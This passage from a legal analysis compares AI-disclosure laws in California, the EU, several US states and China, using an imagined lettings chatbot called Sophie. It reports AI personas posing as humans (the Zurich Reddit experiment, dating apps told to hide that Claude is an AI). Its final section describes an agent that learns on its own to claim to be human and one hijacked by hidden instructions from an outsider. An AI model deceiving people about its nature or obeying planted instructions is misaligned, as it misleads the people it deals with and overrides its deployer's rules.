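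The closest thing to a successor is AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the customer-service chatbots of private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those businesses may not represent a chatbot as human. They must disclose that it is a chatbot wherever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must give customers a simple way to ask for a human. The published summary lists no requirement to prove intent.

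AB 1609 is much narrower than AB 410. Our letting agency is far too small to be covered, as is almost anyone who runs a bot for fun or politics. After AB 410 stalled, a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis of another bill still quoted SB 1001's intent wording as existing law. California has therefore dropped the intent requirement for very large companies talking to their customers, but kept it for other bots that sell things or seek votes.

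### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The word "intended" in the phrase "intended to interact" refers to the system's purpose. A provider that never meant to deceive anyone is still in breach if its design leaves people uninformed.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines. They aren't binding, but regulators are likely to follow them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines' content on 20 July, shortly before the duty began to apply, and postponed formal adoption until the translations were finished. By 5 November, its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

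Paragraph 30 of the July text sets out four conditions for the duty to apply:

1. There is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply is not one.
2. Its provider intends it to interact, meaning that information or actions can pass in both directions. A spam filter doesn't interact, but a system that writes first and waits for an answer does.
3. The interaction is direct. If an employee uses an AI to help draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it herself, the customer is dealing with the employee. The mere possibility that a human could step in is not enough to avoid the duty.
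4. The system interacts with natural persons, as opposed to other machines.

Sophie meets all four, and the guidelines list email among the possible channels. They also cover AI agents that write to outsiders while carrying out a task. But the duty falls on the software company that supplies Sophie, not on the letting agency. Under paragraph 11, the provider must ensure that people are informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it.

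This works well when the software company chose the name "Sophie" and left out the notice, but less well when the company built in a notice and the agency deleted it. Article 50(1) imposes no duty on the agency unless it has become a provider by changing the system enough and putting it into service under its own name. The guidelines' example of such a change is retraining the system on new data, and editing an email template is a much smaller change. A regulator could ask the software company why it let customers switch the notice off. It could also use EU consumer law, which still prohibits misleading omissions by traders.

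The EU and the supporters of AB 410 disagree about who is best placed to tell the flat-hunter that they are talking to an AI. The software company can build one notice for thousands of customers and prevent them from changing it, while the agency can read the replies and see that people are still confused. The argument for a no-intent duty doesn't require choosing between them, and a law could bind both.

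#### When is it obvious?

A provider has no duty to inform people if the AI is obvious, given the context, to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", but under paragraph 42 the provider has to assess and demonstrate this. AB 410 defined a bot as something that a reasonable person could believe is human, so a prosecutor would have had to prove this before any duty arose. Evenly balanced evidence would therefore have defeated the prosecutor's case in California, while in Europe the provider loses.

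Under the guidelines, the provider should first work out who is likely to meet the system, including people it wasn't aimed at, and then consider whether an average member of that audience would realise it is AI. Paragraph 45 limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" about what the person is dealing with. It is not enough that most people have heard of chatbots, because they may still not recognise one. A human profile picture or a natural voice counts against the provider.

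A code-review assistant sold only to professional developers passes, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, if every kind of player would see what it is. A helpdesk chatbot fails if customers may mistake its replies for human ones, as does a robot pet that looks very much like the real animal. Sophie clearly fails, because it has a woman's first name and its audience is anyone who wants to rent a flat.

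The guidelines arguably go further than the Act. Article 50(1) uses the standard of a reasonably observant person, which suggests the exception can apply even if a few inattentive people don't realise they are dealing with an AI. Paragraph 45 of the guidelines rules out the exception wherever members of the public, including children or people with cognitive disabilities, can use the system and would find its nature less obvious. Applied literally, this would exempt little on the open internet. A provider facing a fine would have good reason to ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission has interpreted the Act correctly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

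The Act has one other exception, for systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime. An AI system used undercover may therefore pose as a human, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must disclose that it is an AI. An intent rule would need a similar exception, because undercover operations are intended to mislead people.

#### Which notices count?

Paragraph 38 of the July text lists notices that are insufficient when used alone. The letting agency could not rely on a sentence in its terms and conditions, or on a watermark that only software can read. A banner saying "Services on this website use AI" is too general because it doesn't tell the flat-hunter that her own correspondent is an AI. "This system uses LLMs" describes the technology but leaves her to infer that she is writing to an AI. Signing the emails "Sophie, lettings assistant" is also insufficient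 because an assistant could be human. On the telephone, a distinctive tone may help but isn't enough without spoken words.

A plain sentence at the top of the first email would normally be enough. Under paragraph 40, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to suffice in most cases, and the guidelines note that people stop noticing banners that appear too often. Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice, complaints handling and AI companions.

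The same paragraph also has a rule similar to, but broader than, AB 410's duty to answer truthfully. The system must disclose what it is when someone asks, and also when the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused. If someone looking for a flat writes that she hopes Sophie had a nice weekend, Sophie must tell her that it is an AI. Nobody has to show that the manager read her email, as a prosecutor would under a knowledge requirement.

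Whether Article 50(1) creates strict or absolute liability is less clear than its supporters and critics tend to assume. It contains no express due-diligence defence, but it imposes a duty about design, and a system may still be well designed even if a faulty update removes its notice for one night. However, the guidelines say that people must be "effectively and consistently informed" in operation. A provider with good test logs would have a respectable argument, but no court has yet ruled on it.

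### Stricter rules in Texas, New York, Washington and China

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, has no obviousness exception for government agencies. An agency that offers the public an AI system must tell people that they are interacting with AI, before or at the time of the interaction, even if this would be obvious to a reasonable consumer. A driving-licence office with a chatbot called RoboClerk, for example, must still say that the chatbot is an AI.

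A disclosure rule without exceptions is easier to justify for government agencies than for a poet or a small business. An agency that must always disclose doesn't need a lawyer to assess whether the average Texan would realise they were dealing with AI, and nobody has to argue about it afterwards. Citizens also usually can't choose another licensing office. And the free-speech objections that California faced have much less force when the state is regulating its own bots.

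Texas law is less strict about the form of the notice. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but the agency may provide it through a hyperlink to a separate page. The European guidelines treat a notice that exists only behind a link as insufficient. A rule can thus be stricter about when disclosure is required but looser about what counts as disclosure, and what counts may matter more to someone who never clicks on links.

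The companion-chatbot laws require the notice to be repeated at set intervals. New York's first law requires a reminder every three hours, although it requires the opening notice no more than once a day. Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. California's SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours only for minors, as Castanet reported in *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

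These reminders have a different purpose from the notice the letting agency failed to give. Someone who downloads a companion app generally knows that the companion is software. After a few weeks of nightly conversation, she may still know this and say so if asked, but feel and behave as though somebody were there. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy made this point in its letter supporting AB 410, which it said would "interrupt the immersion" of users.

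An intent element would make no sense in such a law, because an operator can break it without deceiving anybody. That is a better reason to leave intent out than the difficulty of proving it, but it applies only where immersion is the problem. A reminder every three hours would not help flat-hunters, who mostly exchange two or three emails with Sophie over a week.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover systems that imitate human personality and hold emotional conversations. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with an AI. Providers had to remind users again at first use, at each new login, and whenever a user showed signs of becoming too dependent. They also had to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous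 use.

A reminder triggered by signs of dependence is better targeted than one given on a timer, since it should reach the people who need it and leave the others alone. But it requires the provider to monitor users' emotional state closely, which New York's timed reminder does not. The Chinese draft therefore protects people from losing privacy by confiding too much in a machine, but it does so partly through monitoring that also reduces their privacy.

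### The University of Zurich experiment

An experiment on Reddit gives a fairly direct test of whether people have an interest in knowing that they are talking to an AI, and of which change to SB 1001 would protect that interest. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI comments without telling anyone, although the forum's rules required disclosure.

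In some conditions, another AI model was first used to guess a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to that person. Some accounts also used invented identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The AI accounts earned more than a hundred deltas, the mark that users on the forum award to a comment that has changed their mind. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments persuaded people three to six times as often as the human baseline, and that users never raised the concern that AI had written them. The researchers told the moderators after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. Many users were furious. The university issued a warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided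 not to publish, so the persuasion figures have not been peer-reviewed.

This is imperfect evidence that people are wronged even when nothing false is said. The invented rape survivor is a lie in the ordinary sense, and someone can object to it without thinking that failing to disclose AI is wrong in itself. Users also objected to being experimental subjects without their consent, which would have been a grievance even if humans had written every comment. The relevant cases are the comments that made an argument without an invented persona and persuaded somebody. The moderators' complaint covered those too, since they described the forum as a place where people come to talk to other people. A person who changed her mind there might reasonably feel that she had extended a courtesy to a fellow member who did not exist. But nobody seems to have asked the affected users about these comments separately.

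The experiment is clearer evidence against the idea that a missing notice is easy to prove. For four months, thousands of people could see that these comments carried no AI label, but they could not tell from this whether an AI had written them.

SB 1001 would not have covered the experiment, because the researchers sold nothing and, although many of the debates were political, weren't trying to influence a vote in an election. They plainly intended users to take the accounts for people, since the design depended on it. Where they invented a biography, they also knowingly deceived users about the content of the comments. Removing only the intent requirements from SB 1001 would therefore not have brought the experiment under the law.

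Widening the scope and dropping the intent requirement therefore close different gaps. The table applies each change to the Zurich accounts and to two ordinary unlabelled chatbots whose operators kept the default human name without thinking about it. One chatbot sells credit checks on the letting agency's public website, and the other answers questions for a local history museum and sells nothing.

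| Version of SB 1001 | Zurich accounts | Credit-check chatbot | Museum chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| As enacted | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Intent dropped, still only sales and votes | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Intent kept, any subject | Covered where the account invented a biography; doubtful otherwise | Not covered | Not covered |
| Intent dropped, any subject | Covered | Covered | Covered |

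The Zurich experiment therefore supports widening the law's scope but gives little reason to drop the intent requirement. Someone who finds the experiment outrageous but sees nothing wrong with the museum chatbot can keep that requirement and extend the law to every subject. To cover the comments that contained no lies, the law would also have to drop SB 1001's requirement of deception about content and require only intent to mislead people about identity. The case for dropping intent has to rest on the credit-check and museum chatbots, where people are mistaken even though nobody meant any harm.

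The researchers could also have disputed the table's assumption that the Zurich accounts were bots. They said a team member had reviewed every comment before it appeared, which might have taken the accounts outside both SB 1001's definition of a bot and AB 410's new duties. A court might have decided that a quick check for harmful content doesn't turn an AI's comment into a person's, but the wording could still let a careful deceiver deliberately avoid any duty by having a person review each comment.

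Article 50(1) did not yet apply in 2025, and it might not apply if someone repeated the experiment on European users today, because the AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under paragraph 21 of the July guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation need not disclose the AI. A notice would make such a study impossible. Ethical standards for research still apply under the guidelines, but these had little force in Zurich. The university's ethics committee gave the researchers only non-binding advice to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules.

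## The middle position: would a reasonable person be misled?

Maine, California and Oregon have passed laws that require a notice only where a reasonable person would take the AI for a human. The manager's reasons for leaving out the notice don't matter under these laws. If the local history museum calls its chatbot MuseumBot and uses a cartoon dinosaur as its portrait, no reasonable visitor would think a human was typing, so the museum needs no notice. The letting agency does need one, because its assistant has a woman's first name and sends messages like "I hope you enjoyed your weekend."

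The argument for the reasonable-person test is that it ties liability to harm. A visitor who can see that she is writing to software loses little if nobody tells her so. A flat-hunter who thinks the chatbot Sophie is a person is equally mistaken whether the property manager intended this or never thought about it.

The name "middle position" is slightly misleading because the reasonable-person test, like strict liability, does not depend on the deployer's state of mind. A manager who never considered whether users might be misled can still break the law. The test is milder than a rule requiring notices everywhere only because it exempts systems that would not mislead a reasonable person. It therefore helps address the complaint that disclosure laws require too many notices, but not the complaint that they punish people who meant no harm.

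### The FTC's deception standard

The test comes from consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, but it doesn't define deception. In October 1983 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, wrote to a congressional committee to explain how it decided such cases. The FTC (1983) reduced decades of decisions to three elements:

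1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC need not show that it has misled anyone yet.
2. The FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a practice targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, it considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they behave towards a product.

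The FTC's deception standard does not require intent, probably because it protects the buyer's choice, and a false belief undermines that choice equally whether or not the seller intended it. The FTC's traditional remedy was also an order to stop, which takes little blame to justify.

Intent still matters as evidence, and it always helps the FTC. If a seller meant people to understand a claim in a certain way, the FTC presumes that this interpretation is reasonable. An email in which the letting manager says she wants people to think Sophie is a colleague would therefore make the FTC's case easier, though the case could succeed without it.

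Under the first element, an omission is deceptive only if something about the deal created a false belief that the missing fact would have corrected. It isn't enough that consumers would find the fact useful. In one case that the FTC cited, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous owners had used them. Buyers were likely to assume that the cars hadn't been used unusually hard, so the dealer's silence could mislead them. In another, the FTC dismissed a complaint that buyers would think unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska shops were handmade by Alaska Natives, because its staff had produced no evidence that buyers thought so.

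An anonymous chat window is like the case of the unmarked crafts, and the FTC might want a survey or testimony before concluding that people take it for a human. A chat window with the name Sophie and a photograph of a smiling woman is like the case of the used cars. Leaving out the notice could therefore be lawful in the first window and deceptive in the second.

The second element excludes unreasonable mistakes. The FTC quoted its own 1963 decision, in which it reasoned that a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few customers think it came from Denmark. However, a mistake can be reasonable even if most people don't make it. A material practice that misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is deceptive, and the FTC gave no percentage. If one flat-hunter in five takes Sophie for an employee, the practice may still be deceptive even though the other four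 aren't misled.

According to the FTC, a seller who makes first contact through deception may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A notice that appears only on the payment page for the credit check may therefore come too late.

Materiality is the letting agency's best defence. Under the FTC's test, a flat-hunter who prefers to deal with a human doesn't have to show that humans give better answers, but her preference has to be likely to change her behaviour. If she would have bought the same credit check at the same price from a labelled bot, her mistake may not be material. The FTC (2016) kept this requirement when it restated the test for advertisements disguised as other content. Most state AI-disclosure laws that adopt the rest of the standard omit the materiality requirement.

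### The EU rule on misleading commercial practices

The EU adopted a similar test in its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and to cause her to make a decision about a transaction that she would not otherwise have made. This applies even if every statement is factually correct, because the overall presentation can deceive. Article 7 covers material information that a trader leaves out or hides. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and the AI Act later reused those words in its exception for obvious AI.

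The directive addresses the trader's state of mind more explicitly than the FTC does. Article 11 requires national courts or authorities to have the power to stop a misleading practice without proof of intention or negligence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency's brochure said that certain hotels were available only through the agency. The hotels had promised this and then broken the promise, so the brochure was false through no fault of the agency's. The EU's Court of Justice held that a practice can be misleading even if the trader has met the standard of professional diligence.

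The directive applies to traders, so it can cover the letting agency where Article 50(1) binds only the software company. A regulator would need to show that mistaking Sophie for a human was likely to affect a decision about a transaction. The Court of Justice interprets that phrase broadly and has held that it includes a decision to enter a shop. A renter's decision to attend a viewing because they thought a person at the agency had recommended the flat would probably count.

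### Fake people in FTC cases

The FTC has used its standard several times against companies that passed off fake messages as real people. Ashley Madison, a dating site, settled with the FTC in December 2016. According to the FTC's (2016) summary of the complaint, the site's operators used fake profiles of women until August 2014 to lure customers, including 19 million Americans, into becoming paid members. Only paying members could send messages or chat, so a message from one of these "engager profiles" gave a man a reason to pay. The complaint charged the operators with misrepresenting these messages as coming from actual women.

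The order imposed a judgment of $8.75 million, but the operators paid about $1.6 million, split equally between the FTC and a group of states. Much of the case concerned a data breach affecting 36 million users, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money related to the fake women. Reuters reported in Fortune (2016) that another dating site, JDI Dating, had paid $616,165 in 2014 over similar practices.

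NGL Labs ran an app that let teenagers receive anonymous messages from friends. Few people were using it, so in 2022 the company began sending users its own automated messages, such as "I know what you did". The app then offered to identify the sender for up to $9.99 a week. According to the FTC's description of the complaint, paying users got only hints, such as the sender's type of phone, and executives dismissed those who complained as "suckers". The FTC (2024) also quoted a message in which one founder wrote of the users that "all they get is fake questions". In July 2024, NGL and its two co-founders settled, agreeing to pay $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 civil penalty. The settlement also resolved charges about children's data, recurring fees and false claims about the company's AI moderation.

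In September 2025, the FTC made nearly the same allegations against Iconic Hearts, the company behind another anonymous messaging app, Sendit. According to the FTC, Iconic Hearts sent users messages such as "have you done drugs", presented them as coming from the users' friends, and sold a weekly membership to people who wanted to know who had sent them. The FTC listed the case as pending in November 2025, and no outcome is publicly known.

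In each case the FTC could proceed without proving what the defendants intended, but the evidence of intent was unusually good. Sending a teenager an invented accusation, for example, has to be deliberate. Ashley Madison and NGL settled, and the Sendit case has no known outcome, so no judge is known to have decided in any of them whether a reasonable person would have been fooled. The cases show that the standard can deal with deliberate fraud, but they give little indication of how it would apply to an agency that kept a default name.

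The nearest example from 2026 comes from a news report rather than an FTC case. In September, *Looking for love?*, a Digital Trends article, reported that the AI company Anthropic had found more than 20 dating apps using its model Claude to pose as women. In two weeks that April, over 4,700 invented personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who bought virtual coins to keep talking. The apps' instructions told Claude to hide that it was an AI and to make excuses when asked for a video call. The apps would fail every test discussed so far, because a prosecutor could probably prove intent from the instructions, the customers reasonably believed the women were real, and the apps did not disclose the AI.

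### Maine, California, Oregon and Colorado

The clearest reasonable-person law is a single sentence in section 1500-DD of Maine's commercial code. *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (Maine Legislature, 2025) prohibits using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that she is dealing with a human. There is no violation if the consumer receives clear and conspicuous notice that she is not. A breach violates Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows the state's attorney general to sue.

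Sophie would very probably need a notice in Maine. The manager's purpose is irrelevant, and the agency couldn't argue that people would have bought the credit check anyway, because the section has no materiality element. The threshold is also lower than the FTC's, since the section requires only that a consumer "may" be misled, while the FTC requires that this be likely. The section also has no due-diligence defence, so if a software update removes the notice overnight, the agency is in breach as soon as the next email is sent.

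Amy Kuhn, the bill's sponsor, said consumers "deserve open and honest communications" from customer service, according to the Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers by promoting transparency*. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 both require a notice for companion chatbots if a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot was human. SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Oregon's law takes effect a year later. Both exempt customer-service tools, so they wouldn't apply to Sophie. The laws differ on what makes a chatbot a companion. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains, California's definition depends on what the system is capable of, which could bring in a tutoring or coaching program that can sustain a relationship. Oregon's definition depends on how the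 system behaves, for example whether it remembers personal details between sessions and starts emotional conversations.

A private person can sue under either law. Oregon lets someone who has suffered a loss or "other injury in fact" recover at least $1,000 per violation. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that the Oregon law doesn't define a violation. A user who chatted every night for a month might therefore have a claim for one violation or for thirty.

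The reasonable-person test suits companion apps less well than customer service. Most users already know that a companion is software, and timed reminders like Washington's address their immersion regardless of what they believe. California and Oregon require such reminders only for minors. For adults, they rely on the reasonable-person test, which will seldom require disclosure unless the app is presented as something other than software.

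Colorado's 2024 AI act contained a much broader rule, which required businesses to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law requires notice when automated technology materially influences decisions on matters such as hiring, lending or insurance. It excludes language systems that only provide information, so a chatbot that tells people whether a flat allows cats would need no notice, however human it seemed. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

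Complaints about the complexity and burden of the whole act, especially its risk-management duties, drove the change. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quoted a sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, as saying "It was pretty aggressive", apparently about the earlier act. There is little reason to think the reasonable-person exception was the problem.

Colorado also has a new chatbot law, HB 26-1263, which applies from the same date. Its supporters describe its reach differently. Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026) refers to a notice for users generally, while the Colorado House Democrats mention a notice for minors. Colorado is therefore no longer a clear example of the reasonable-person test.

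### Utah's retreat

Utah chose a different compromise, which relies on the consumer to ask. Its first law, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, took effect in May 2024 and created two duties. Businesses that used generative AI with consumers had to disclose it if a consumer asked or otherwise prompted them to. People in occupations that need a state licence or certificate, such as therapists, had to disclose it prominently at the start of every interaction. Neither duty depended on intent to deceive.

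Less than a year later the legislature cut both back. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who had sponsored the original act, also sponsored the amendments. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), he thought the original wording covered too many businesses whose use of AI was unlikely to do consumers much harm. The amendments limited the law to systems designed to simulate human conversation, which excluded low-risk messages such as automated confirmations of dental appointments.

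SB 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), has been in force since 7 May 2025. It requires an ordinary business to disclose its AI only when a customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Asking "Are you a real person?" would qualify, but a customer who writes "Hope you had a nice weekend, Sophie" would not have to be told, despite being more thoroughly mistaken than the one who asks.

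Licensed and certified professionals must still give notice at the start, but only if the interaction is high-risk. An interaction is high-risk if it involves any of the following:

- collecting sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data;
- giving personalised advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision, such as medical or legal advice;
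- any other use that Utah's consumer-protection division adds by rule.

Davis Polk's summary and Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) join the first two conditions with "and", but the bill uses "or". An intake bot that records a patient's symptoms and gives no advice is therefore high-risk under the bill, but it would not be if both conditions had to be met. The credit check could make Sophie high-risk too, because property managers generally need a licence in Utah and a credit check involves collecting financial data.

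SB 226 also added a safe harbour. The state can't bring an enforcement action over these duties if the AI clearly and conspicuously discloses what it is at the outset of the interaction *and* throughout it. The AI can do so by stating that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant. The agency could probably qualify by opening Sophie's first email with such a sentence and signing every later email "Sophie, AI assistant". (Gluck's chart has "or" here as well, but an opening sentence alone isn't enough under the bill.)

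Disclosing AI use without being asked is more than the law otherwise requires of an ordinary business, which could stay silent until somebody asked. In return, the agency no longer has to worry about whether a flat-hunter's remark amounted to a clear question, or whether the language model answered an oddly phrased one correctly. The safe harbour may also protect an agency whose labelled bot denies being an AI when asked, because the bill does not make truthful answers a condition of that protection. A drafter who copied the clause would do well to add that condition.

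Utah kept a stricter rule for mental-health chatbots, where it thought the stakes were higher. According to Gluck's summary, HB 452, passed in the same session, requires these chatbots to disclose that they aren't human before a user gains access, again at the start of a conversation if she has been away for more than seven days, and whenever she asks.

The table compares the main duties by what triggers them. It leaves out the extra protections for minors.

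| Law | What triggers the duty to disclose | Would the agency need a notice for Sophie? |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, section 1500-DD | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Yes |
| California, SB 243 | A reasonable person would take a companion chatbot for a human | No, customer service is exempt |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | The same | No, customer service is exempt |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Any interaction with a companion chatbot, then every three hours | No, customer service is exempt |
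| Utah, SB 226, ordinary businesses | A clear question from the customer | Only if a flat-hunter asks |
| Utah, SB 226, licensed occupations | A high-risk interaction | Probably, if Sophie collects financial data |

Utah's rule for ordinary businesses requires disclosure only when someone asks. This avoids any argument about what a reasonable person would think, but it protects only people who already have doubts. A flat-hunter who assumes Sophie is real won't think to ask, so the business doesn't have to tell her.

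### Can a company know in advance?

Critics who favour an intent requirement object that a company can't predict what a court will think a reasonable person would believe. The agency knows whether it is trying to fool people, but not how many of its customers Sophie fools, and under the FTC's approach fooling a significant minority is enough. Its customers include students who use chatbots every day and pensioners who have never knowingly used one. Critics who favour a fixed notice also object to the uncertainty. The Future of Privacy Forum, comparing the three West Coast laws, found California's and Oregon's trigger more flexible than Washington's timetable but less clear about when the notice has to appear.

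The answer can also change over time, even if the chatbot doesn't. AI systems write more like people than they used to, which makes users more likely to mistake them for people and widens the duty to disclose. But the public is also learning to expect bots, which has the opposite effect. Familiarity is one of the factors the FTC listed in 1983, so this second trend is a recognised part of the test. An unlabelled chat window might need a notice in 2026 but not in 2030, without any announced change in the law.

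A reasonable-person test with Maine's wording could also require less of companies as trust in online conversation declines. Suppose 100 reasonable flat-hunters write to Sophie. Two think she is human, 30 realise she is software, and 68 aren't sure. Hardly anyone has been misled into *believing* that Sophie is human, so the agency has a fair argument that Maine requires no notice. Yet 70 of the 100 don't know what they are dealing with, and a notice would tell them something they want to know. The EU's exception for obvious AI wouldn't exempt the agency's supplier, because it applies only where people would realise they are dealing with an AI.

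Drafters can fix this without returning to an intent requirement. They can require a notice unless a reasonable person *would realise* that she is dealing with an AI, which also protects people who are unsure. Colorado's 2024 act was close to this.

The objection that Maine's test is uncertain is easier to answer, because a company can nearly always avoid having to predict what a reasonable consumer would believe by adding a notice. Companies have also worked under the FTC's version of the test for more than forty years, in advertising that raises much subtler questions than whether a customer is talking to a person. A legislature could reduce the remaining doubt by combining Maine's trigger with a safe harbour like Utah's and giving examples of sufficiently conspicuous wording.

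This reply weakens the test's appeal as a moderate option. If every company with a doubtful case adds a notice to be safe, the reasonable-person test works in practice much like a general duty to disclose with an exception for obvious bots. One remaining difference is that the state has to prove that people may be misled, so it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The test also exempts MuseumBot and its dinosaur. But it doesn't protect someone whose project depends on leaving people unsure. A reasonable reader may well take an unlabelled poetry bot for a poet, and Maine's law exempts the poet who runs it only because she isn't trading with consumers.

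### How "should have known" differs

Some rules against fake people depend on what the business *should have known*, which is a different test from whether a reasonable person would be misled. For example, part of the FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews prohibits buying or selling fake signs of social-media influence, such as followers generated by bots, to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. The buyer or seller breaks this part of the rule only if it knew or should have known that the signs of influence were fake.

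The reasonable-person test is a negligence standard, and it makes sense for fake followers. A restaurant that pays a marketing firm to promote its account may not know that 5,000 of its new followers are bots. It seems fair to ask whether warning signs such as a suspiciously low price would have alerted a careful owner. The letting agency already knows that Sophie is a chatbot, so for chatbots the test would have to be whether the agency should have known that the notice was missing or that customers were confused. An actual-knowledge requirement would have to concern the same facts.

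The two tests then give different results. If the overnight update removes Sophie's notice, the agency breaks Maine's law at once. Under a "should have known" rule, it would not be liable until a careful agency would have noticed, which might be the next day or at the next monthly check. Or suppose the agency tests Sophie on a sensible sample of customers, who all recognise a bot, and so leaves out the notice. If the sample turns out to be unrepresentative and many later customers are fooled, the agency would probably escape liability under a negligence rule because it was careful, but its care is no defence in Maine.

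The reasonable-person test also changes which evidence is relevant. Forty emails asking about Sophie's weekend help to prove negligence only if someone at the agency read them or should have. Under the reasonable-person test, they are evidence of how ordinary people understand Sophie, even if they went to an inbox that a careful agency would have had no reason to open.

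## Do autonomous AI agents make intent rules unenforceable?

So far, anything misleading about Sophie's emails has started with a human choice to pick a woman's name, keep the default or leave out a notice. This is less certain with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through several steps, choosing actions and messages that no human wrote or approved one by one. The letting agency might give one its booking calendar and an email account, and tell it to fill next week's viewing slots. If the AI agent then introduces itself to flat-hunters as a member of staff, perhaps nobody at the agency wanted them to believe that.

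Intent rules can apply to AI agents even though software has no intentions. SB 1001 concerns the intent of the person who uses the bot, and that intent may be easy to find, depending on how the agent came to pose as a human.

### Four ways an agent can come to pose as human

In each of these cases, the agent ends up signing its emails "Sophie, lettings team", giving no notice that it is an AI, and claiming to be human when someone asks.

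1. Ordered: the manager tells the agent to pass itself off as a colleague.
2. Unplanned: the manager sets only the goal. The agent tries several kinds of email, gets more replies when it writes as a person, and carries on doing so. Nobody at the agency knows.
3. Tolerated: the case begins in the same way, but after two weeks the manager reads a summary which mentions that emails in a human voice are filling more slots. She is delighted and changes nothing.
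4. Manipulated: the manager told the agent to disclose that it is an AI, and it did. Then an outsider emails it hidden instructions, which it follows as if they came from the agency, and it starts telling flat-hunters that it is human.

The table applies three simplified rules to the agency. The intent rule forbids using a bot on any subject with intent to mislead people about whether it is a bot. It omits SB 1001's other elements so that they don't affect the results. The reasonable-person rule is Maine's. The no-intent duty requires whoever uses the agent to ensure that it gives notice at the start and answers truthfully, as AB 410 would have. None of the three has a due-diligence defence.

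| Case | Intent rule | Reasonable-person rule | No-intent duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Breach. The instruction shows the manager's purpose. | Breach. A reasonable flat-hunter would take Sophie for an employee. | Breach. The agent gave no notice. |
| Unplanned | No breach on the ordinary reading. No human wanted anyone misled. | Breach. Flat-hunters are just as mistaken, and nobody's purpose matters. | Breach. The agency had to ensure disclosure and didn't. |
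| Tolerated | Doubtful, and only from the day the manager found out. She knew people were mistaken, but knowing is not the same as wanting. | Breach from the first email. | Breach from the first email. |
| Manipulated | No breach by the agency. The outsider may have broken the rule by using the agency's bot. | Probably a breach, though the agency can argue that the outsider was the one using the agent in a misleading way. | Breach, if "ensure" has its plain meaning. |

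The manipulated case favours the intent rule, since the agency gave the right instruction and somebody else undid it. Adding a due-diligence defence to either of the other rules would also protect the agency, provided it had taken reasonable precautions against this kind of attack. The ordered case is straightforward under all the rules. The argument about agents therefore depends mainly on the unplanned case and, to a lesser extent, the tolerated one.

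The unplanned case is plausible. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake online identities without authorisation to pressure a real person.

### Whose state of mind counts?

An intent rule can still cover the unplanned case if someone's state of mind can be attributed to the agency. The obvious first candidate is the person who gave the instructions.

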